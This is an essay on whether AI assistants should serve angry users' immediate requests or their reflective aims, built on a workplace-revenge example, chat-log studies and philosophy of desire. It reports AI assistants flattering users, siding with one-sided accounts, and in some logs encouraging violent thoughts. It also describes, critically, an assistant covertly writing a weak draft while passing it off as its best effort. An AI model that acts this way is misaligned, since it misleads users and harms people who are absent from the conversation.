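# Should AI assistants serve what users want in anger or what they endorse on reflection?

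## What angry users say and what an assistant can do

People often turn to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude when they are angry with someone. They describe what the other person did and what they would like to happen to that person, and many ask in the same message for help writing a reply, filing a complaint or getting even. What they want while angry can differ from what they want a day later. Developers therefore have to decide which of those wants an assistant should serve, how it can tell someone venting from someone with a settled aim, and whether it should refuse some requests no matter who makes them.

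In a hypothetical case, a user writes late at night that a colleague took credit for their work and won the promotion. "I could kill her," the user adds, and then asks for an email to the whole company that will ruin her. The assistant has only the user's account of events, and it can't tell from the text whether the user often talks like this.

### What the message may contain

The user plainly feels wronged by someone in particular. Beyond that, a message this short could reflect any of the following.

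| Element | What it is | Where it might sit in the message |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Anger, humiliation, envy | Everywhere |
| Fantasy | Imagining physical harm to someone, with no thought of using it as a guide to action | "I could kill her" |
| Wish | Wanting something bad to happen to her, whoever brings it about | "I could kill her"; the hope that she is ruined |
| Request | Asking the assistant to do something | The email |
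| Threat | A statement that one intends to harm someone | "I could kill her", if the user is serious |
| Intention | A decision to act | Sending the email; much less clearly, violence |
| Plan | Steps towards the act: a target, a means, a time | The email, which has a target and an audience |

Threats and intentions are easy to confuse. People make threats they don't intend to carry out, and some people who intend harm tell nobody.

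"I could kill her" appears in three rows of the table, and the wording alone doesn't show which one is right. The U.S. Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), which concerned a man who sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. The Court separated "true threats" from jokes and hyperbole, and gave "I am going to kill you for showing up late" as an example of a harmless remark. That sentence states an intention, which "I could kill her" does not, yet hardly anyone would call the police over it. The Court also held that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, regardless of what the speaker intended. That test fits the invented case poorly because the colleague never sees the words.

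The request is ambiguous too. Some people who ask for a scorching email mean to send it. Others may only want to see it written down because they are venting, that is, expressing anger or trying to be heard without meaning to act on it. *From Dyads to Groups* (2026), an experiment on emotional support from AI, includes sample replies to the post "I am angry with a person named James." One suggests writing James a letter and not sending it. An email draft can serve the same purpose, but the assistant cannot see whether the user sends it. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* sorts messages into asking (49%), doing, such as drafting text (40%), and expressing (11%), and an angry user's request for an email fits both of the last two categories.

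The email is more likely to lead to harm than the most alarming sentence in the message. It has a target, an audience and a purpose, and once it is drafted the user only has to press send. The alarming sentence is the vaguest in the message and has no means, time or place.

Software that scans for violent language has trouble with these distinctions. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, used a language model to label 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A single label for violent thoughts covered threats, plans and desires, but excluded fiction, role play and metaphor. Given a written definition and the three preceding messages for context, the model flagged 133 messages as violent thoughts. Two of the researchers read all of them and confirmed 82 (61.7%). For suicidal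 thoughts, they confirmed 69 of 81 (85.2%).

### What people usually bring

Few people with a grievance talk about killing anyone. The evidence is indirect, because companies tend to sort chat logs by topic and have no category for anger, but it is consistent. Even in the logs that Moore and colleagues collected from people whose conversations had gone badly wrong, the 82 violent messages were only about one in 4,800. Ordinary anger shows up as a text to a partner, a complaint to an employer, a furious review or a break-up message.

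*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's maker Anthropic, found that about 6% of sampled conversations sought advice on what to do in the user's own life. Of these, 26% concerned careers and 12% relationships. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, though Anthropic counted conversations rather than messages. Elon University's May 2026 poll, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, found that among Americans who use AI for company or emotional support, 31% had used it to deal with family issues and 30% with legal matters. None of these figures measures quarrels separately, but they cover areas of life where people quarrel.

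In a poll of 200 human resources professionals by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, 60% suspected that AI had played a part in at least one employee's formal complaint (*Over half of UK businesses suspect AI is behind employee complaints*, 2025), though suspicion is weak evidence. Gordon (2026), in *Strategies for managing the use of AI in employee disputes*, reports from a lawyer's perspective that employees used to submit short, factual complaints and now submit long ones full of legal language, often with few facts.

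Couples use assistants in much the same way. *ASIDE* (2026) surveyed young adults about using AI after conflicts with a partner and found that 59.3% had used it to analyse what happened and 55.9% to infer what the other person was thinking or doing. One participant complained that her partner's AI "had kept exaggerating and deepening the conflict" after he gave it only his side.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and found a cluster of about 50 cases in which people sent partners, exes and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many of these users regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me." The true number of people with regrets is surely higher, since most do not go back and tell the chatbot. The researchers also excluded conversations in which the user showed malicious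 intent, so a request to ruin a colleague might not have been counted.

### The possible replies

The assistant can listen, agree, question, help with all or part of the request, or decline. In rare cases someone can also raise an alarm. A single reply can combine several of these.

The assistant can listen, which means acknowledging the anger and reflecting back what the user has said without judging the colleague. If it also agrees, it says that she is a thief who deserves what is coming. It could ask what happened, what the user hopes the email will achieve, and whether "I could kill her" was a figure of speech. Full help means writing the company-wide email. Partial help might be a factual note to the user's manager with dates and files attached, or a draft that the user agrees to leave until morning. If the assistant declines, it can do so curtly, or it can explain why and stay in the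 conversation.

The company, not the assistant, usually raises the alarm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and the company may close the account. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

The young adults interviewed for *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) wanted an assistant that would first let them vent their aggression, before it affected the dispute, and then help them work out what to say to the other person.

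It is harder to say whether an assistant can listen to users without agreeing with them, and researchers who label chatbot replies distinguish the two differently. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) has one label for affirming a user's feelings and another for endorsing the user's beliefs. Suppose a user complains about a partner and the chatbot answers, "Sounds like his priorities are elsewhere." Under the paper's labelling rules, this counts as affirming feelings, although it is a claim about the partner. *BenSyc* (2026), a benchmark built on Bengali conversations, has a five-level scale from dismissing the poster's view to escalating it. Its simpler two-way version counts even emotional support and reassurance as siding too much with the poster. Moore and colleagues separate validating a user's anger from encouraging violence. After users voiced violent thoughts, the chatbots in their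 logs validated the feelings 59.6% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbots encouraged the violence, 17% and 33.3%, so that rate is unclear.

An assistant can reasonably distinguish between claims about the user and claims about the colleague. It has decent evidence that the user is furious, because the user said so. Its only evidence that the colleague stole anything is the word of the user, who has a stake in the dispute. The assistant can therefore say "That sounds infuriating" without endorsing the accusation.

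Training pulls assistants towards the wrong side of that line. Developers train a language model on a large amount of text, then adjust it so that its replies suit users. As Sharma and colleagues explain, a common way to do this is to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict human judgments of replies, and then use its scores to train the assistant further. Companies now also train on synthetic material generated from written rules for the assistant's conduct, but human feedback still plays a central part. Most of that feedback records expressed preferences, meaning what people ask for, choose or rate highly at a given moment. One result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. One of Anthropic's examples is Claude agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them when it has only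 that person's account. Using an automatic classifier, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships.

### What an assistant could be serving

The choice among replies depends on what the assistant is supposed to serve. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, sets out six candidates in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) and finds something missing in each of the first five.

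The simplest option is for the assistant to follow the user's instructions, which here means writing the most ruinous email it can, true or false. Gabriel illustrates the danger with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. An assistant that follows expressed intentions does better, because it works out what the person meant. The angry user presumably wants to expose the colleague without getting fired for libel, so the assistant would write a calmer, better documented email, which might also do the colleague more damage. Gabriel points out that people can intend harmful or unethical things, and an assistant that understands such an intention will carry it out more competently.

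Revealed preferences are the ones a person's behaviour shows. Suppose a user has asked for five furious emails this year and sent none of them. This could mean that they like having drafts, but it fits equally well with their having wanted to send every email and lost their nerve. Gabriel raises the general problem that many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour. Everyday choices also reveal little about what people want in rare situations, and losing a promotion to someone who took credit for your work may well be one. Some preferences are also malicious, as when people want to see others fail painfully.

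Gabriel's fourth candidate is informed preferences, or what the user would want if they were rational and had the facts. The user may not know, for example, that the colleague had already tried to correct the record. Many users who learned that would drop the email, but others would not. Gabriel draws on David Hume to argue that a person can have full information and reason well about means while pursuing any goal, including harm to others. A calm and well-informed user could still want to ruin the colleague, and would probably be more effective at it.

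The next candidate is the user's interests, or what is objectively good for them. For the angry user, these include their job, their reputation and their standing with colleagues. These interests count against most versions of the email, but only because those versions would backfire. If an email would get the colleague sacked and the user promoted, the user's interests alone would be no reason to object to it. Gabriel makes the same point with the example of theft, which may be in a person's interest even if they have no right to do it.

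The last option is to align the system with values, so that it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. The colleague's claim to fair treatment can then count in its own right. The difficulty is deciding whose values to use and who gets to choose them. Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than trying to identify the one true moral theory. One familiar model is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which would let users act as they wish unless they harm someone else.

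Three positions on the angry user draw on different parts of this list. The first is that the assistant should serve the present request, because only the user is entitled to say what they want. The second is that it should serve what the user would still endorse after calm, informed thought, which may include a wish not to want revenge. The third is that it should keep to limits that no user can override, because the colleague can be hurt and has no say in the conversation.

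The positions often agree. All of them allow a factual note to the manager if the user asks for one. They disagree about the email. At one in the morning, someone who would serve the request writes it, while someone who would serve the reflective aim suggests waiting. If the user returns at noon, rested and with the facts checked, and asks for the same email, both may write it, and then only a fixed limit would protect the colleague.

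## The case for serving what the user asks for now

People who hold this position think that users should decide what to do about their own grievances. They need not admire revenge. In their view, an assistant asked for a furious email may say that sending it looks like a mistake, but should then write it. Philosophers and economists developed the main arguments for this view with governments, employers and political opponents in mind, so applying them to a chatbot takes some care.

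### Whose quarrel it is

The classic statement is Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), where he argues that adults have the last word in matters that concern only themselves. Others may advise or warn a man, even when he doesn't want it, but "he himself is the final judge." This is partly because he has far more at stake in his own life than almost anyone else does, and partly because he knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can. Outsiders who overrule him have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and are easy to misapply even when true.

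The point about knowledge applies well to an assistant, which has only a few minutes of one person's account. It doesn't know whether the user complained quietly twice last year and got nowhere, whether the manager is the colleague's friend, or whether the user has another job lined up and no longer cares about this one. A developer's rule that angry people shouldn't email the whole company is the kind of general presumption Mill distrusted, made by someone who hasn't met the people it affects.

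In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is certain to collapse and there is no time to shout, a bystander may seize the man, because the man doesn't want to fall in the river. If the bridge only might collapse, the bystander should warn him and let him cross, since only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. The company-wide email is a risk of this second kind, because it could end the user's career at the firm or finally make someone look into the matter.

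Mill makes an exception to his rule for children, for the delirious, and for anyone "in some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents the full use of reflection. He lists this state with childhood and delirium, so he presumably means people who can't think, and most angry people can. If the exception covered all strong anger, the rule would protect no angry user. A user who can list the dates, name the recipients and explain what the email is for probably falls outside the exception, though a few lines of text are weak evidence either way.

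The colleague is a bigger problem for anyone relying on Mill, who says that acts that injure other people "require a totally different treatment" and lists malice and "resentment disproportioned to the provocation" among the moral vices. But he doesn't forbid all harm. Whoever wins a post causes a loss to the other candidates, and Mill thinks society should step in only when someone has used fraud, treachery or force. On that view, the user can't complain about merely losing a promotion but can complain about stolen credit. They could presumably report the theft truthfully even if the report damaged the colleague's prospects. Mill's argument gives the user authority only over risks to themselves, so any authority to hurt the colleague has to come from somewhere else.

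One might also object that declining to write an email prevents nothing, since the user can still write it. Mill lets people act on a low opinion of someone by avoiding him or withholding optional favours, so a friend who refuses to write the email takes away nobody's liberty. This objection seems right that Mill's argument doesn't oblige an assistant to help. It only permits help, since he holds that people may advise others to do whatever those others may do. Defenders of serving the user's current request have to add that an assistant is more like a word processor than a friend, and that a refusal built into a tool that millions of people write with works more like a rule than like one person's choice. Even then, Mill was unsure whether the freedom to advise extends to people who make a living by encouraging the conduct in question. That doubt should worry developers, because AI companies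 profit from users' taste for agreeable assistants.

### Whether the user has a truer preference

People often argue against taking an angry request at face value because the user doesn't "really" want it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize the same idea in economics in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

Economists traditionally assumed that people have stable preferences that don't depend on how a choice is presented, and they judged policies by how well those preferences were satisfied. Experiments made that assumption hard to keep. In one, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. In another, workers choosing a free snack for delivery a week later picked unhealthy snacks more often in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, although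 their hunger that day wouldn't affect their hunger a week later.

Many behavioural economists treated such inconsistencies as mistakes. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, ask what someone would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification", a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

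Their first objection is that purification works only if the purified preferences stay the same across contexts. If those shifted too, the purifier would have no fixed target. Purifiers must therefore assume that everyone could, in principle, reason their way to a complete and consistent ranking of the options, and that ordinary psychology gets in the way. Infante and colleagues describe this as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and point out that nobody has given a psychological account of the agent. The popular division of the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one doesn't provide that account. The slow system evolved later and seems mainly to support the fast one, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a full set of preferences by itself.

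In their thought experiment, Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is more prominent on the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe without any limits on attention, information, intelligence or self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, and he still feels Joe's pull towards the more prominent option, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. If rationality requires him to rank every pair of options, he can make up a ranking, arbitrarily if he has to, but Joe didn't have that ranking all along.

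The angry user is in a position like Joe's. At one in the morning they want the email, and at noon they would rather drop it. Calm is a context just as anger is, though a purifier treats the noon preference as the real one. At noon the user may care less about the stolen credit because they have a meeting at two and find confrontations tiring. Even if they knew everything about the colleague, the firm and libel law, they would still have to weigh public vindication against a quiet working life, and the facts may not determine which matters more. Someone who chooses vindication when angry and quiet when calm may have made no error for the assistant to correct.

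Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are simply mistakes. A household that wants cheap energy but picks the more expensive of two tariffs for the same product has failed by its own standard. An angry email can fail in the same way, for example if the user wants the credit restored but the draft accuses the colleague of doing something on a day she was on leave.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends a version of purification based on structural rationality, which roughly means coherence among a person's attitudes, rather than on an inner agent. For instance, an assistant could notice that the user wants to keep the job, believes the email will end it and wants to send the email anyway. It could point out this conflict without assuming that the user has a hidden self. But coherence alone doesn't determine which of the three attitudes the user should give up.

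The more serious objection is that if there is no true preference to recover, the request made at one in the morning isn't a true preference either. The mug experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. People's requests conflict from one day to the next, and an assistant that serves each in turn will write the accusation on Tuesday and the apology on Wednesday. Gabriel doubts that the preferences people reveal in their behaviour have any authority. People choose things that harm them because they don't know better, are addicted, heavily discount the future, or want to hurt themselves.

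Infante and colleagues propose thinking of citizens as principals and officials as their agents. They note that people who know their choices vary with context might still want their agents to respect those choices. That is plausible for many users, but it depends on who is entitled to choose, as Mill's argument does. The critique of purification weakens one rival to the user's present judgement but gives no independent reason to obey that judgement.

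### When the anger is justified

In 1965 James Baldwin and William F. Buckley debated at the Cambridge Union whether the American dream had come at the expense of black Americans. Buckley conceded much of the history but argued that black anger would only hurt black people. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) grants for the sake of argument that anger often makes things worse, and asks whether it can still be the right response to what happened. In her view, anger is apt only if it responds to a real moral violation, not just a disappointment. The angry person must also know of the violation, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it. It would be disproportionate, for example, to stay furious for life at a friend who lied about liking your cooking.

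Two common responses to angry people ignore whether they are right. One explains the anger by its causes, as when a sexist says that a woman is only angry because she is shrill. The other points to the anger's consequences, as when the unfaithful lover in Srinivasan's example says that getting angry will just make him cheat more. An assistant can politely do either to a user who says a colleague stole their work. It can treat the anger as a symptom ("You sound exhausted, try some slow breathing") or warn about its consequences ("This could hurt your career"). Both replies may be kind and true, but neither addresses whether the colleague stole the work.

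Srinivasan thinks apt anger has value even when it leaves the angry person worse off. She compares feeling it to appreciating beauty rather than merely knowing that something is beautiful. So anyone who tells a wronged person to drop their anger for their own good has to explain why prudence should take priority. She also argues that victims of injustice suffer a further injustice, which she calls affective injustice, when they have to choose between justified anger and improving their situation. This most affects people whom others already stereotype as violent or shrill. Cherry (2022), in *Political Anger*, similarly asks philosophers to take seriously the burdens they impose when they recommend moderating anger or giving it up.

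Srinivasan also does not accept the compromise of letting people feel angry as long as they don't act angry. For many people, a raised voice is part of being angry, and for writers such as Baldwin, sharp words were too. An assistant that rewrites every furious draft in polite, impersonal language may remove part of what the user meant to say.

How much of this applies to the company email depends on facts the assistant doesn't have. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, finds Srinivasan's argument persuasive but notes that calling anger apt requires a separate theory of what counts as a wrong. It also requires knowing what happened. If the user had good grounds for blaming the colleague but was mistaken, Srinivasan would call the anger excused but inapt. Her main subject is systematic injustice, which an office rivalry might not involve. She thinks anger calls on other people to recognise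 the wrong, which gives the user some reason to write to the whole company. But she distinguishes wanting a wrongdoer to see what they did from wanting revenge, and trying to ruin someone over one promotion looks like revenge.

Srinivasan's argument also protects fewer people than Mill's, because she defends only anger about a real wrong, while Mill would let users run their own risks even if they are mistaken about the colleague.

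### A last message to an abusive partner

Suppose a user has left a partner who hit them, is staying with a sister, and asks for a harsh final message: "I want him to know exactly what he is." The arguments for serving the present request are all stronger here than they were for the company email. A truthful message wouldn't deprive the partner of anything he has a right to. The user knows from experience how he reacts and whether he would read a gentler message as an invitation to talk. Even if they felt more forgiving last month, that doesn't show that they really want to forgive him. If their account is true, their anger is clearly apt, and they seem to want him to recognize the wrong he did. If the assistant suggested a more balanced tone, it could sound like one more person telling them they are overreacting.

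The message might provoke him, so the assistant should warn the user, as Mill would warn someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. It should ask whether he knows where the user is staying and whether the user is safe there, and say plainly why it is asking. If the user still wants the message, the assistant should write it.

The same case also raises the best objection to serving present requests. In a passage Gabriel quotes, the economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have had a life of misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than luckier people. They come to want less because they think they can't hope for more. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but something women have to put up with. She eventually left, and later helped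 other battered women report their cases to the police.

The user might have asked a year earlier for help apologising to the partner for making him angry. An assistant that serves the present request would have written a good apology. Waiting for the user to calm down might not have helped either, because people can calmly adapt to mistreatment over many years. In this case, the furious message may be closer to what the user wants for themselves than the calm apology was.

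Classical liberals distrust this line of thought. *Amartya Sen as paternalist*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank, argues that Sen's treatment of adapted preferences tends towards a dangerous paternalism. The worry is reasonable, since an outsider who can dismiss one contented choice as adaptation can dismiss any choice they dislike, including a decision to forgive. But an assistant can respond to adaptation without overruling anyone. On Nussbaum's account, Vasanti had lacked the idea that the abuse violated her rights and the law. An assistant asked to write the apology can say that hitting a partner is a crime, that the user didn't cause it, and where they can get help. A frightened user may still want the apology to keep the peace tonight, and they may be right that it will.

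### What it takes to override the user

A presumption in favour of the user's own judgement survives these objections, at least where the risks fall on the user. Anyone who wants to override it has to give a reason that applies to this user and this request. A false belief behind the request could be enough, as could a stated aim that the email would defeat, or signs that the user can't think clearly at all. The user's anger isn't enough, and neither is a general belief that angry people regret their emails. The user may also have said that they wish they didn't want revenge. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built his account of free will on wishes of this kind. Harm to the colleague is a separate kind of reason. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, hold that assistants must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, so on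 their view the user's judgement alone could not settle every case.

The presumption also affects how an assistant may disagree. Infante and colleagues describe Hausman and Welch's distinction between rational persuasion, which leaves people in control of their decisions, and steering people by exploiting flaws in how they decide. Arguing against the email is persuasion, but an assistant that deliberately writes a weak email and passes it off as its best effort has made the decision for the user and hidden that it did so. If the assistant won't write the accusation that the colleague is a thief, it should say so and let the user decide whether to add the sentence.

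## The case for serving what the user endorses on reflection

Some angry people dislike what they want. A user may ask for an email that will ruin a colleague and add, "I hate that I'm like this." Some people think an assistant should serve the user's reflectively endorsed aims, those the user would still stand behind after calm and informed thought. They would give that remark more weight than the request. They usually borrow their account of the conflict from philosophers writing about free will rather than about how a helper should act.

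### Wanting not to want revenge

Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known account in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). He calls a desire to do or not do something, such as send the email, a first-order desire. People also have second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have particular desires. Frankfurt calls the first-order desire that moves someone to act their "will". A person who wants a certain desire to be their will has a second-order volition.

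He needs the extra term because people can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. His example is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug, to understand them better, but doesn't want to take it. Similarly, an employee whom everybody takes advantage of might wish to feel some desire for revenge, as proof of having some pride, and still not want to hurt anyone.

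In the 1971 essay, Frankfurt compares three drug addicts, none of whom can resist the craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving and fights it. Both the craving and the wish to abstain are literally his, but he sides with the wish to abstain, so he can say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. An angry user resembles the unwilling addict if they have resolved to let the promotion go and have muted the colleague's messages, yet are typing the request at one in the morning anyway.

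Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't have stopped himself. An angry person with the same attitude toward his anger keeps a folder of a colleague's worst emails and rereads them whenever the anger cools.

The wanton addict has no second-order volitions. He may want the drug and also want to abstain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. A wanton can still think clearly and calmly. A wanton angry user might ask shrewd questions about whom to copy on an email and when to send it, without ever considering whether they want to be moved by a desire for revenge. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks adults act wantonly more or less often. One person could probably be all three kinds of angry user in a single evening.

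Forming a second-order volition doesn't require calm. Frankfurt notes that a person may be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming second-order volitions, and that these needn't express a moral view. A furious user can form one on the spot, such as "For once I want to be someone who hits back," but nobody yet knows whether the user endorses that aim on reflection.

### From owning a desire to helping with it

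The philosopher Scanlon observes that the question of when a desire "belongs to" a person unites Frankfurt's early and late work. Answering it doesn't settle what anyone else should do about the desire. For example, a pharmacist who learns that one customer is an unwilling addict and another a willing one would still have to decide whether to sell to either.

Frankfurt's later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2005), come closer to the helper's question. In them he argues that merely having a desire gives a person "a problem" and not a reason. He imagines being struck, out of nowhere, by a desire to kill his beloved son, which firing his pistol would satisfy. In his view, the desire gives him no reason to fire, not even a weak one outweighed by his love, because he rejects it completely. If the unwilling user rejects the wish to ruin the colleague in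 the same way, that wish gives the user no reason to send the email. Frankfurt is discussing a person's own reasons, so concluding that the assistant has no reason to write the email takes a further premise, and there are two plausible candidates.

One argument appeals to autonomy, on which respecting people means helping them act on the desires they identify with and not strengthening the ones they disown. Frankfurt compares a disowned desire that someone acts on anyway to a tyrant, who has power but no legitimate authority. An assistant that turns such a desire into a polished email with a list of recipients makes it easier to act on. Some Claude users who regretted sending messages it had drafted said "it wasn't me", much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict might say about taking the drug.

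The autonomy premise is narrow, though, and gives no reason to slow down a user who is glad to be angry. *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* also distinguishes the desires that are a person's own from those the person would need to be autonomous, so owning a desire may not be enough even for autonomy. And respecting autonomy usually includes letting people make the final decision. If a user says, "I hate that I'm like this, but write it," the premise supports reminding them that they hate being like this, but it gives much weaker support for ignoring their request.

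The other possible justification is that people's lives go better when they get what they would want after calm and informed thought. This covers the willing and wanton users too, because it doesn't depend on any conflict they feel now. But it is more paternalistic, because it allows an assistant to act on a preference the user has never expressed. Frankfurt partly supports this justification. Following Spinoza, he treats acceptance of one's own motives as the highest good a person can hope for, since being divided against oneself is distressing and sometimes disabling. But he adds that someone at peace with themselves may still suffer terribly and fail at everything, so well-being must require more than inner harmony.

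### Why the second desire should count for more

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson asked what gives second-order desires their authority, since they are just more desires. If the user wants to ruin the colleague and also wants not to be moved by that wish, the second desire merely competes with the first, and the user might not care which prevails. A third-order desire could back the second, but then the same question arises about the third. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and argued that when someone commits decisively to a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves nothing further to ask. Watson found this arbitrary, since refusing to go higher doesn't explain why the last desire has any special standing. "I hate that I'm like this" could be passing self-disgust, which is as much a mood as the anger is.

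Watson distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. His example is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees nothing good in the injury, not even a small benefit outweighed by the risk of arrest. Watson roughly identifies people's values with the principles and ends they would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as making for a good and defensible life. He thinks most values concern what to do, and that people normally ask which course of action is worth taking before they ask which of their desires should move them. This helps an assistant choose better questions, because a user at one in the morning can more easily answer "What do you want to have happened by next month?" than "Do you want to want this?"

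The anger in the promotion case is more complicated than the squash player's urge. Watson says in a footnote that, unlike lust, most emotions, including resentment, involve beliefs and some sort of valuation. The user believes that the colleague took credit for their work, and values fair credit. So the email probably fits another mismatch Watson describes, in which people value what they want but want it more strongly than they value it. The user may value exposing the theft less than keeping the job, and still want to expose it more than anything else tonight.

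Anger can also change what people say they value. Watson describes desires that affect a person's judgement only while they last. Before and after, the person thinks what they desired isn't worth pursuing, and once calm they regret having thought otherwise. A user who writes "people deserve to know what she is" could be stating a lasting principle or a conviction that will be gone by the next morning. The difference shows only over time, and the assistant may have only one message to go on.

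Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt eventually admitted his notion of a decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". His later work relies on wholeheartedness. People are wholehearted when they are moved by the desire they want to be moved by and no other desire, at any level, opposes it. The regress stops because they have no reservations left to prompt another question.

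In the 2005 lectures, Frankfurt also says that people identify with their own desires by default. They needn't approve of a desire to make it theirs, and may accept it in "weary resignation". It stops being theirs only if they push it away. On this view, an assistant doesn't have to look for signs that an angry user endorses the anger. The anger belongs to the user unless they show some resistance to it, and many angry messages show none. Frankfurt's later view therefore supports serving the present request more than the story of the three addicts suggests.

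Rage can make someone wholehearted by crowding out whatever conflicts with it. Frankfurt partly answers this problem by distinguishing being wholehearted at a given moment from caring about something. Someone might wholeheartedly want to flick a crumb off the table and not mind if the wish disappeared, but caring about something means wanting to go on wanting it. So it's useful to know whether the user would be sorry or relieved to wake up tomorrow with no wish to ruin the colleague. If they would be relieved, they don't care about revenge in Frankfurt's sense, however badly they want it tonight.

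### Plans and policies

In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Michael Bratman describes adult humans as agents who reflect on their motives, form plans and policies, and see themselves as carrying out projects over time. De Mello Ribeiro (2022), in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, explains that Bratman's account of autonomy centers on higher-order policies, which Bratman calls self-governing policies. Some of these concern how much weight to give a consideration when deciding what to do. A user might have a policy of giving no weight to the pleasure of seeing someone humiliated, or of never sending anything on the day they wrote it in anger. Such a policy has a better claim than a mood to represent where the user stands, more because it has shaped what they do for months or years than because of its place in a hierarchy of desires.

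*A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) also offers a way to think about users who want to accuse someone on Tuesday and apologize on Wednesday. It takes up Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. If he decides to stay, then reconsiders and goes to fight, both choices rest on something he values, so he governs himself each time. But he governs himself less well over the whole period than he would have by sticking to his first decision. By the same reasoning, an assistant has some reason to remind a user of what they decided last week.

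That reason can support sending the email as easily as holding back. A user who calmly decided in March to expose the theft, but loses their nerve in April, would also govern themselves better over time by sticking to the plan. Bratman does let people change their plans when they learn something that gives them good reason to, and he calls it stubbornness to carry on regardless.

Users can also try to bind themselves in advance, for instance by saying, "Whatever I tell you tonight, don't help me write to her." Ulysses did this when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the sirens. Bratman grants that Ulysses managed himself successfully, but says he didn't govern himself while the ropes held him. An assistant that keeps to the earlier instruction may be doing the user a real favour, but it is also restraining them at that moment, and it would be misleading to say it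 is simply letting them run their own life.

Policies and values can also be formed in bad ways. In his introduction to the 1982 anthology, Watson points out that the citizens of *Brave New World* might have perfectly ordered second-order volitions, and admits that brainwashing is a problem for his own account too. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts structural accounts, such as Frankfurt's and Bratman's, with the procedural accounts of Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele. On procedural accounts, autonomy depends on how a person came to endorse a desire as well as whether they do. If friends, or an assistant, have spent three weeks telling the user that only weak people forgive, the user may now endorse the grudge wholeheartedly, but a helper would want to know how they came to endorse it.

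### Advice from a better-informed self

Someone who starts from well-being can avoid much of this by asking what the user would want with better information. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which meant repeatedly bringing the relevant facts vividly to mind at the right times. The angry user would repeatedly picture the colleague opening the email, the meeting with human resources and the job interviews afterwards, and see whether they still wanted to send it.

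Peter Railton's version in *Moral Realism* (1986) treats a person's fully informed self as an adviser. What matters is what that adviser would want for the actual person, given that person's circumstances. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Similarly, an informed version of the angry user might feel no need to confront anyone, yet know that the actual user will lie awake for months if they stay silent, and so want them to write something.

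David Sobel doubted that any one adviser could compare all the lives open to a person. He argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the adviser would have to know what each life is like from the inside, and that knowing one that well can spoil the capacity to appreciate another. Someone who fully knows what it is like to fight every slight might be unable to grasp the contentment of someone who barely notices them. The order in which the adviser samples the lives could also affect the verdict, and if the adviser forgets each life before trying the next, it is unclear how they could compare them at the end.

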